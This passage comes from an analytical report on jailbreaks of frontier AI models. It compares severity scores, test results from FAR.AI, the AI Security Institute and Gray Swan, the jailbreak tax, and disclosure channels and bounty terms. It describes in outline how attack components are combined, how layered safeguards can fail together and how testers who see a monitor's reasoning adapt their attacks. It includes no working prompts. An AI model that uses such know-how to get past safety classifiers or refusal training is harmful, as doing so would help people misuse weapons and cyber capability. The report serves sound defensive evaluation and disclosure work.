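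B may be worse, since slight help to a very large number of criminals adds up, but the points cannot establish this. They are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks on each axis without showing how far apart they are. The step from 3 to 4 on capability gain could be far larger than the step from 0 to 1 on discoverability, yet each adds one point.

Addition is defensible because risk factors often multiply, and adding on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. For example, a technique that does twice the damage per target and works on twice as many targets does four times the damage. Anthropic calls its levels "logarithmic in spirit", which fits this interpretation. It also explains why zero capability gain needs its own rule, because a zero factor makes the whole product zero, and adding a zero doesn't have that effect.

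However, the defence works only if a point on any axis multiplies the risk by about the same amount. If each point tripled the risk, B would be 27 times as serious as A. A similar multiplier on every axis is a strong assumption, and testing it would require good data on the harm that different jailbreaks cause. The campaigns run with Claude showed that the public record contains little such data.

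Anthropic's assessors could use their discretion to raise A's rating. The Forum's approach is more predictable, because a high capability gain automatically sets a minimum for A's rating and a low one limits how high B's can go. With separate figures for severity and likelihood, an engineer would also see at once that A is dangerous but hard to obtain, whereas B is mild and common. A's developer has time to work on a repair while the technique stays secret, but should restrict who learns of it, whereas secrecy would not help B's developer because B is already common.

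### 0DIN's score

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* rates a technique from 0 to 10 with a weighted sum:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The table defines them and works through 0DIN's own example.

| Term | Definition | Value in the example | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BV (blast radius) | Vendors affected, divided by vendors tested | 3 of 5 = 0.6 | 1.50 |
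| BM (model blast radius) | Models affected, divided by models tested | 7 of 10 = 0.7 | 1.05 |
| RT (retargetability) | Subjects affected, divided by subjects tested; zero if the technique cannot be moved to another subject | 2 of 3 = 0.667 | 2.00 |
| FD (fidelity) | Average quality of the output, out of 100, divided by 100 | 80 of 100 = 0.8 | 2.40 |

The contributions add up to 6.95.

None of the four terms compares the output with what an attacker could get elsewhere. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) explains that fidelity, which can be mistaken for capability gain, measures how much prohibited content a model outputs. A complete and accurate answer scores well even if the same information is available in libraries.

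The example could therefore score 6.95 with 0DIN and CJS-0 with Anthropic. Suppose that one of the two affected subjects is hacking, and that the jailbreak makes seven models give detailed, correct help with finding flaws that free scanners already detect. 0DIN's score rises with the number of models and the quality of the answers. Under Anthropic's scheme, the assessor gives zero for capability gain because the scanners do the same job, and the assessment ends there.

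The two schemes can rank jailbreaks in opposite orders. Suppose a technique works on only one of the ten models tested and on only one subject, but makes that model find critical flaws that no other tool can. With perfect fidelity, its 0DIN score is 10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0 + 0.3), or 3.65, about half the score of the jailbreak that duplicated a free scanner. Anthropic's assessor would probably give the same technique full marks for capability gain. In 0DIN's formula, affecting more vendors and models can add up to four points, whereas Anthropic treats other models' ability to do the same work as a reason to lower the score.

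0DIN's formula suits a bounty programme, which has good reason to value a technique that defeats many vendors' safeguards, because each vendor has something to repair. Averaging the 0DIN score with the CJS level would produce a number with no clear meaning. In a failure chain, the 0DIN score belongs beside the failed safeguard, as evidence of how widespread the weakness is, and the CJS level belongs beside the capability the attacker obtained.

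0DIN's score also changes with its test set. The score now caps the number of models at 31, but an 0DIN page from May 2026 gives the cap as 45. If the cap is the number of models tested, a jailbreak that works on 20 models now scores 0.3 points more than it did in May, though it is no more effective. The effect is small, but scores a few tenths apart may not be comparable unless they come from the same test set.

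### Developers as their own assessors

Anthropic has a clear stake in how jailbreaks are rated. 新智元 complains that the company writes the rules and benefits most from them, since a regulator that adopted the scale could use it to decide when a model must go offline. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own scoring system, and would prefer the scale to be maintained by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. OWASP is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased.

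According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic is drafting the scale with partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers reported the June jailbreak. Their involvement gives some protection against rules that suit only Anthropic, but less against rules that suit AI developers in general. The Forum has the same limitation because all six of its member firms develop AI models.

Who scores a jailbreak, and on what evidence, matters more than who owns the scale. Capability gain is especially hard to judge. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the risk factors in one model of an AI-assisted attack, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Some were much more confident than others. Two honest assessors could easily disagree over whether a jailbreak deserves 0 or 1 for capability gain, and on Anthropic's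 scale that point determines whether the other three axes count.

A shared rubric at least makes such disagreements easier to locate. When Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak different CVSS scores, anyone could compare their entries and see where they disagreed. A developer can let outsiders examine its rating of a jailbreak in the same way by publishing the four axis scores and the tools it used for comparison, since "CJS-1" alone would give them little to check.

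Outside testers can supply part of the evidence for a severity rating. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, presents tests of how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. This cost gives some indication of how hard a technique is to find and use, but assessing the capability gain requires comparing what the jailbroken model produces with what attackers already have.

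### What CVSS teaches about using a score

CVSS has given security teams a common language for nearly two decades, but many organisations misused it by fixing flaws strictly in order of score. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The score describes how bad a flaw could be in general, but leaves out whether anyone is exploiting it and whether an attacker can reach the affected machine.

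Security specialists built other tools to fill these gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses more than 1,400 features of a flaw and its surroundings to estimate the probability that somebody will exploit it within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work. However, EPSS does not account for how important a machine is to its owner. With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an organisation answers a series of questions to decide how to respond to a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with SSVC.

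Jailbreak ratings for ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly a technique could become a problem, not whether criminals are using it. A jailbreak equivalent of EPSS, which forecasts the exploitation of software vulnerabilities, would need many recorded cases of exploitation, and most of that evidence is in developers' private logs. A developer could build such a forecast for its own service, but it would miss cases its monitoring had not detected.

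The missing context matters even more for AI systems than for ordinary software. Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can act on a company's production systems by itself, which could do more harm even if the technique is identical. A developer cannot know what every customer has connected to its model, so the customer has to add this information. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances either.

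A threat model should use a CJS level as an input when ranking threats, not as the ranking itself. An engineer who runs an assistant with access to payroll data might reasonably rank a CJS-1 jailbreak of that assistant above a CJS-3 jailbreak of a model the company uses only to draft advertisements. The CJS-3 jailbreak may still be more dangerous to the public, but that is for the model's developer and the government to deal with.

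### When a low rating hides a broken safeguard

A jailbreak can show that a safeguard does not work without giving the attacker anything useful. Anthropic's scale rates such a finding CJS-0, or "informational", which a manager may take to mean that no action is needed. Ferreira notes that a zero under the Forum's framework also does not mean that the jailbreak is harmless.

新智元 argues that the Amazon finding would have been rated CJS-0 because weaker models could reproduce it, and that Fable 5 therefore never needed to go offline. That rating follows if one accepts Anthropic's comparison with other models, but the comparison did not include harder material. A zero may mean either that the test was easy or that the technique is harmless, and because scoring ends at zero, nobody has to examine the technique's breadth before filing the result.

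Before giving a zero, assessors could try the technique on a test set of increasingly difficult flaws and see where the jailbroken model stops. If they have not, "not yet determined" would be more accurate than zero.

Scoring jailbreaks separately can also understate the risk when defences are layered. Suppose that one jailbreak gets past a model's refusal training, but a classifier blocks every dangerous answer. Another gets requests past the classifier, but the model declines them. Both score zero because neither gives the attacker anything alone, yet together they might unblock everything. Anthropic lists combinations with other open findings among the reasons to raise a level, which would cover this case, but it also says that scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. Assessors need to be able to raise a level from CJS-0 too, or they will miss the combination.

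Anthropic is right to judge severity by what an attacker gains, since a scale that treated every bypass as serious would make the dangerous ones hard to pick out. The failed safeguard needs its own entry in the incident record, with the layer that failed, the reason if known, and whether the developer has repaired it. The entry should stay open until the repair is complete, even when the jailbreak's severity is zero.

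## What safeguard tests show about GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals

In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, and none worked reliably. A few days earlier, OpenAI had reported in a system card that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for the model in every round of its tests. These results can both be true because FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks, while the Institute's testers adapted theirs and could see parts of the safeguards that ordinary users cannot.

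### FAR.AI's test

*AI Security Leaderboard* describes attacks that FAR.AI built from 67 components, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. FAR.AI sent them to four leading models through their developer interfaces, with the companies' own safeguards in place.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every combination against every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI screened them in three stages. A combination first had to succeed on half of eight requests from a domain, then on half of another 24. FAR.AI tested the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and called a combination universal for that domain if it succeeded on more than three quarters.

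| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Many of the 448 combinations that succeeded against Grok 4.5 share components, so they do not represent 448 separate weaknesses. The tester's choices succeeded far more often than random ones (77% versus 6.3% for Grok, 46% versus 1.8% for Gemini), but mostly in the same domains. FAR.AI concludes that expertise helped the tester exploit known weak points more effectively but did not reveal new ones.

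The costs cover only queries, not the work of building the toolkit or the effect of any account bans. They also depend on the method used to estimate them. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards, which appears to be a simple average. The paper also gives a stricter estimate of $206, which assumes that an attacker confirms a technique is reliable and gains little from near-copies of it. Both sums are small, but a comparison between models should use a single method.

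The announcement contains a more serious error. It says an attack that cost $58 drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but the paper records no universal jailbreak of that model in biology. The paper is therefore the better source for an engineer to cite.

A second tester, F5, which sells security products, reached a similar ranking. Its *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) put Fable 5 at the top of the August security table and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In a later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third. A threat model should therefore list a poor result under the version tested, since it may not apply to the developer's next model.

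FAR.AI also turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found jailbreak of these kinds can reliably obtain usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that other developers already run, so a model that fails it lacks protection that competitors have. Passing shows much less, and FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A minimum standard is still useful at present. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

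### Which layers held

FAR.AI also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, and recorded how often a company's system blocked a request before the model generated anything. Fable 5's system blocked every one at that stage, so the results are little evidence of how well the model's refusal training would work on its own.

Sol's system blocked at least 80% of the biological and cyber requests at this stage, but fewer than 20% in the other domains. The model still gave a harmful answer to only one of the 360 requests, so in chemistry, for example, either refusal training or a later check must have stopped nearly everything. The early blocks probably mattered more in cyber, because without them Sol had refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests.

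For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, biology was the only domain in which the system blocked most requests before the model answered, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak. This supports FAR.AI's advice that developers add filters that work independently of the model, but the evidence comes from only two models, and FAR.AI's grading was least reliable in biology.

### What a count of zero can establish

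Three automated graders decided whether each answer counted as a success. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand and checked the graders against them. The graders missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology, but they rarely counted a failure as a success.

Misses on this scale matter a great deal because a jailbreak counts only if the graders record it as working on 75% of requests. If they missed the same share of every technique's successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that threshold (0.75 ÷ 0.764). In biology, even one that always worked would score only 67%. The share missed evidently varies between techniques, because ten of the tester's combinations reached 75% in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. But the zeros in biology are still weaker evidence than the other zeros.

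FAR.AI's staff read 100 answers from GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, and after a second, blind review judged that none was a successful jailbreak. The graders therefore seem to have missed few successful jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. This offers some reassurance about Sol, although FAR.AI did not repeat the check on it.

Chance is the other limit on what a zero can establish. Let *p* be the share of random combinations that would count as universal. The probability that 1,000 independent draws all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

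*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

For Sol and Fable 5, the 95% upper bound on the share of such combinations that the test would have recognised as universal is 0.3%. If the share were higher, a search of this size would have found at least one more than 95% of the time. The bound comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides three by the number of trials.

FAR.AI's components allow more than 100 million valid combinations. If the random draws were a fair sample of these combinations, the result is compatible with as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks of Sol.

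The $14,200 comes from the same rule. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would try about 333 combinations on average before finding one that worked. The sum is a lower limit on average spending, although FAR.AI describes it as the least that an attacker would have to spend. At that rate, about one attacker in ten would succeed by the time they had spent a tenth as much. The figure is the same wherever FAR.AI found no working combination, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it cannot be used to tell whether Fable 5 or Sol is safer.

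The bound holds only for attacks chosen the way FAR.AI chose them. Against Gemini, the success rate rose from 1.8% with random selection to 46% when a person picked from the same components. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to design the next attempt and may use techniques that were never in the set, so no number of failed random draws can put an upper bound on that attacker's chance of success. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because they are expensive to run at this scale, but it acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

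### The AI Security Institute's jailbreaks

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing. In each, the Institute found and reported universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, and OpenAI improved its safeguards in response. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and many took only hours to develop. OpenAI says it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks by the launch, but the Institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. These findings are more credible than most claims in a system card because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

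The Institute's testers had information that a criminal would not have. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the AI monitor that applied it, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary user learns little about why a request failed, but a tester with this feedback can tell which attempts nearly worked and concentrate on those.

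The two tests differed in other ways too. The last row of the table is an interpretation, not something either tester claims.

| | FAR.AI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of attacks | Fixed in advance | Revised in response to results |
| View of the safeguards | The same as a customer's | The monitor's reasoning, the policy and the classifier labels |
| Tasks | Questions, some with a scripted follow-up | Included long tasks with many steps |
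| Version | After release, with OpenAI's fixes | Before release, between rounds of fixes |
| Closest real attacker | Someone with public techniques and a modest budget | A skilled team with unusually good inside knowledge |

Because the versions differed, Sol's clean result may be partly due to the Institute's findings, which OpenAI had used to strengthen the safeguards a few days earlier. The testers may also have defined "universal" differently. FAR.AI required success on more than three quarters of 72 requests. OpenAI asked four private testing firms for success on "multiple examples" as a first check, and does not state what threshold the Institute used.

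Other models show the same split. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. CNAS reported that the Institute had also jailbroken Fable 5.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single attempts with attacks that continue over several turns. Against GPT-5.4, 2.74% of the single attempts and 24.68% of the longer attacks succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2.19% and 11.16%. Cisco sells security products and so has an interest in alarming results, but it also reports that three Amazon models did better against the longer attacks than against the single attempts.

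The actor, the first link in the failure chain, determines which test an engineer should rely on. For a fraudster who copies techniques from a forum, FAR.AI's result is the closer match, and Sol's safeguards look strong. For a state group with months to work, the engineer should assume it will find a universal jailbreak and give more weight to monitoring, account bans and defences outside the model.

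### Whether a bypass weakens the model

An attacker who gets past the safeguards might get worse answers, because an elaborate jailbreak can make the model's answers less focused on the question. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. If it were large, a universal jailbreak would be less dangerous than it sounds.

For the best models it is small. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. They used harmless science questions, mainly in biology, so that they could grade the answers without producing anything dangerous. They measured the loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

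loss = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without it

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost 33.1% on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended most on recall.

These averages understate how much of a model's accuracy a good attacker can preserve. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under one automated attack. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers, the same attack also got between 92% and 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past the latest classifier. The attack doesn't require seeing the safeguards' internals, so inside access like the Institute's helps an attacker but isn't essential. An outsider would still have to run the attack's search without losing their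 account, which Anthropic's researchers did not have to worry about.

OpenAI found that a jailbreak barely reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's performance in a hacking test. It spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and ran the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added more protection.

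The 83.0% measures how much of the model's ability remains when the technique is used, so it belongs in the capability row of a failure chain. The 10.0% and the later zero measure how much gets past the safeguards, so they belong in the row above. A reader would conclude from the 83.0% alone that Sol is defenceless, and might conclude from the zero alone that the technique is harmless.

The evidence on long tasks is less settled. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues found an average performance loss of 40% when a jailbroken version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI tested its best jailbreak on hacking, whereas the 40% is an average over several jailbreaks on a different task. An attacker with a choice will use the jailbreak that reduces performance least.

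Zhu and colleagues studied only one family of models, and most of their 28 jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. They also assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Even so, they are right to advise that a risk assessment should not count on the jailbreak tax unless somebody has measured it for that model, jailbreak and task. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were correct, so its counts are better evidence of safeguard failures than of what an attacker would have gained.

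### Chemical and biological misuse in late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. It measures how often a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan reports these rates for three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

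GPT-6.2 Sol is a different model from GPT-5.6 Sol, so its result cannot fill a gap in the older model's record. These percentages also do not show that safeguards got worse after FAR.AI's zero counts in July. FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on most requests in a domain, while Gray Swan counts individual successes, so a model with no universal jailbreak can still fail once in every 35 attempts.

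The difference matters more when an attacker needs many answers. Suppose a weapons project requires 20. At GPT-6.2 Astra's biological rate of 2.9%, getting them would take about 690 attempts on average. With a universal jailbreak that works three times in four, it would take about 27. The extra attempts give the company far more chances to notice the account through monitoring, which is a good reason for developers to worry most about universal jailbreaks. An attacker who needs only one answer has an even chance of getting it within about 24 attempts at the 2.9% rate, if the attempts are independent.

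In Gray Swan's public competitions, people adapt their attacks to the models they are testing. In the late November competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But the attacks in a benchmark are fixed, so a new model may resist them and still be vulnerable to an attacker who develops new ones.

### What outsiders can check

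All these testers publish totals and withhold working prompts. FAR.AI describes its stages, thresholds, error rates and cost formula, and shows two shortened transcripts without the jailbreaks that produced them. Its charts show which components worked best but label them only by number. Zhu and colleagues leave out the full text of their jailbreaks. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private partly to keep them out of the data that developers use to train models.

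Readers can check much of this without access to the prompts. They can calculate the 0.3% bound from the number of draws alone, and they can use FAR.AI's published table of grading errors to confirm that the graders agreed with the human labels on 534 of 600 answers, or 89%. Comparing FAR.AI's announcement with its paper shows the mistaken claim about Grok and biology. Another tester's ranking, such as F5's, provides a rough check on the order of the models, but not on the size of the gaps between them.

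Readers cannot check whether an answer the graders accepted would have helped anyone, or whether FAR.AI implemented each technique well. Implementing a good technique badly would make every model look safer than it is. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix the weaknesses. It offers the same version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers, who could settle these questions.

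The Institute's findings on Sol are harder to assess because OpenAI's account gives almost no numbers. OpenAI does not state how many rounds there were, how many jailbreaks the Institute found, or how many hours each one took. It also does not say whether a tester with only a customer's view could have found any of them. Like the counts and dates missing from Anthropic's 2025 reports, these details would not help an attacker. Knowing whether a customer's view was enough would be especially useful in deciding how much weight to give the result.

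## Reporting a jailbreak and deciding what to publish

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety non-profit MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say he received only an automated reply. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, does not appear to have responded publicly to this account.

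xAI may have fixed the flaw without telling him, so its silence does not prove that it ignored him. But a researcher who hears nothing cannot tell whether the company fixed the flaw or never read his email, so he cannot judge when it is safe to publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence. They cite legal scholars who warn that a developer's own record of its model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. The incentive is plausible, but they have no evidence that it influenced xAI. Ignoring reports is also a poor legal strategy, since the researcher keeps a dated copy of the email.

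### The channels for reporting

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the researcher to discuss the work. The current terms are in OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (9 July 2026) and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (16 March 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, from April, gives the company's confidentiality rule in the most detail. Anthropic also opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned in July.

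| Programme | What it accepts | Who can submit | Reward | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 | Under the April terms, no prompts, answers, findings or communications |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they took part |
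| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA | None | The finding, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the two paid programmes cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' terms mention only biology. Barton-Cooper's evidence about a chemical weapon would not have qualified unless the same technique also worked on the biology questions.

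They also write that a researcher outside these programmes has nowhere to disclose such a jailbreak safely to a developer, which is slightly too strong. Anthropic's May 2026 security bounty policy excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. That is still much less than a reporting process, since Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days but does not clearly extend the promise to jailbreaks.

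Some secrecy in the biology programmes is reasonable, because publishing a working attack or the test questions Anthropic gives participants could help someone build a weapon. But participants also need Anthropic's consent to disclose jailbreaks it has already resolved, while Anthropic may publish anything they submit. When the company finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to follow "the industry standard 90-day disclosure deadline", according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Its published terms for biological jailbreaks contain no comparable deadline.

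The ban on outside disclosure also appears to stop a participant from warning a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. The Fable 5 programme expressly allows such warnings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic, which needed to show the government a credible process for cyber jailbreaks after the June suspension. The timing supports this explanation, but the subject matter may also have contributed. The owner of a computer system can often patch a flaw that a jailbroken model has found, but there is no comparable fix for a population's vulnerability to a new pathogen.

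Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA that would cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. It would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reporting systems, notes that Google accepts some prompt attacks in its vulnerability programme but sends complaints about prohibited content elsewhere. Google's reason, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, is that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback buttons and a form for illegal content inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found no way to describe a technique rather than a single bad answer, and no guarantee of a response.

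They also dispute Google's premise, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic provides evidence for both sides, since it trained a classifier against the Amazon technique in under three weeks but also expects some jailbreaks to have no near-term fix. Google's reason is a fair objection to a bounty that pays per flaw and then closes the case, but a weak one to a monitored inbox, because a company should want to hear early about a problem that takes months to fix.

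### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software companies and researchers argued about the same questions for years before they settled on coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports since 1988. When a researcher reports a flaw, CERT/CC works out which vendors are affected and helps them prepare fixes under an embargo, during which everyone keeps the details private. It then publishes an advisory. The embargo avoids giving attackers a head start, and the advisory prevents vendors from keeping the flaw secret.

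Jailbreaks fit this arrangement badly in three respects. First, they seldom have a clean patch. A programmer can often correct the faulty code behind a software flaw and then confirm that the attack no longer works. Retraining a classifier lowers the success rate of one technique, but a variant may still get through. Anthropic concedes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. The embargo should end when the flaw is fixed, but for a jailbreak somebody has to decide what counts as fixed. A sensible test would include variants that the developer did not use for retraining.

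The developer of a hosted model can apply a fix for every customer at once, as happened with EchoLeak, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep the vulnerable version forever.

A jailbreak that defeats one company's model may also work on several others, so an embargo that ends when the first company is ready would expose the rest. Software has the same problem when many products share a component, but those vendors can look up whether they use the component, while somebody has to test each model to find out whether a jailbreak works on it.

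The evidence in a jailbreak report can itself be dangerous. A screenshot that proves a jailbreak worked may contain weapon instructions, which everyone who receives the report can then read. If the evidence includes child sexual abuse material, even possessing it may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give researchers any guidance on handling such evidence.

### FLARE-AI and sharing between developers

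*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) called for standard reports, protection for researchers and shared infrastructure. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released on 1 July 2026, is an attempt to build some of that infrastructure.

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most had no field for whether the researcher had already published the flaw or was about to. Developers need that information because they should work in a different order if publication is a week away than if it is three months away.

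A FLARE-AI user first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool shows guidance on the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required and up to 30 are available. The tool then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests developers, coordinators and incident databases to send it to. The user can remove any of these recipients, or download the report and send it by hand. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy, so attackers have one fewer target.

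Most of FLARE-AI's delivery system was unfinished at launch. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the tool routes reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but Lauren McIlvenny of CERT/CC described that connection as still to come. Once it exists, she said, her team will be able to examine a flaw across platforms, give it a CVE number and notify all affected vendors (Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, because its designers have tested it only in trial sessions with security researchers.

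Sending one report to many recipients saves the researcher work but increases the chance of a leak. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking the payload (an invented figure), the chance of a leak among 12 recipients would be about 11%. The researcher can reduce this risk by sending everyone a description of the failure class and giving the payload only to developers who need it to reproduce the attack.

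Developers could also warn each other. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, but exchanges would be confidential, so outsiders would see little evidence of them even if they happened. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Even heavy use would leave gaps, because the six members that the Forum lists do not include xAI or the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models.

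### The proposed clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose closing these gaps with an independent clearing house. It would accept reports year-round from researchers whose identities it had verified, grade the reports on one rubric, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a developer-financed fund, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

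Under the government process that CNAS prefers, CAISI and the National Security Agency would also authorise public disclosure. Government testers could assess dangerous outputs that a private body should not hold. But giving officials the final say on publication would recreate the problem with the NDAs, since a government may also have reasons to suppress an embarrassing finding. Foreign developers would probably be slow to cooperate with an American intelligence agency. An independent body seems the better recipient for most reports, with government experts called in for those involving weapons.

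Industry funding would be a weakness of the independent version, because developers could threaten to withdraw their money over a grade they disliked. Publishing the statistics on a fixed schedule would make this pressure easier to notice.

Both proposals differ from the clearing house for software vulnerabilities that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. Anthropic has promised to take part in it. A flaw that a jailbroken model finds in a company's software would belong there, but it isn't clear that the jailbreak itself would.

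### Arguments for and against publication

The best argument for publication is that private reports are easy to ignore. A developer that hears about a jailbreak in confidence has to pay for the fix and gets no public credit for it, but once its customers have heard, it has to respond. Publication also warns people who can protect themselves, such as a company that could disconnect a vulnerable model from its payroll. Suppressing publication is also risky, because a researcher who sees no acceptable way to disclose a jailbreak may post it in anger or sell it.

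Security specialists have long accepted this reasoning for software. Anthropic endorses it for flaws found using its models and quotes the US government's view that responsible disclosure is "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases.

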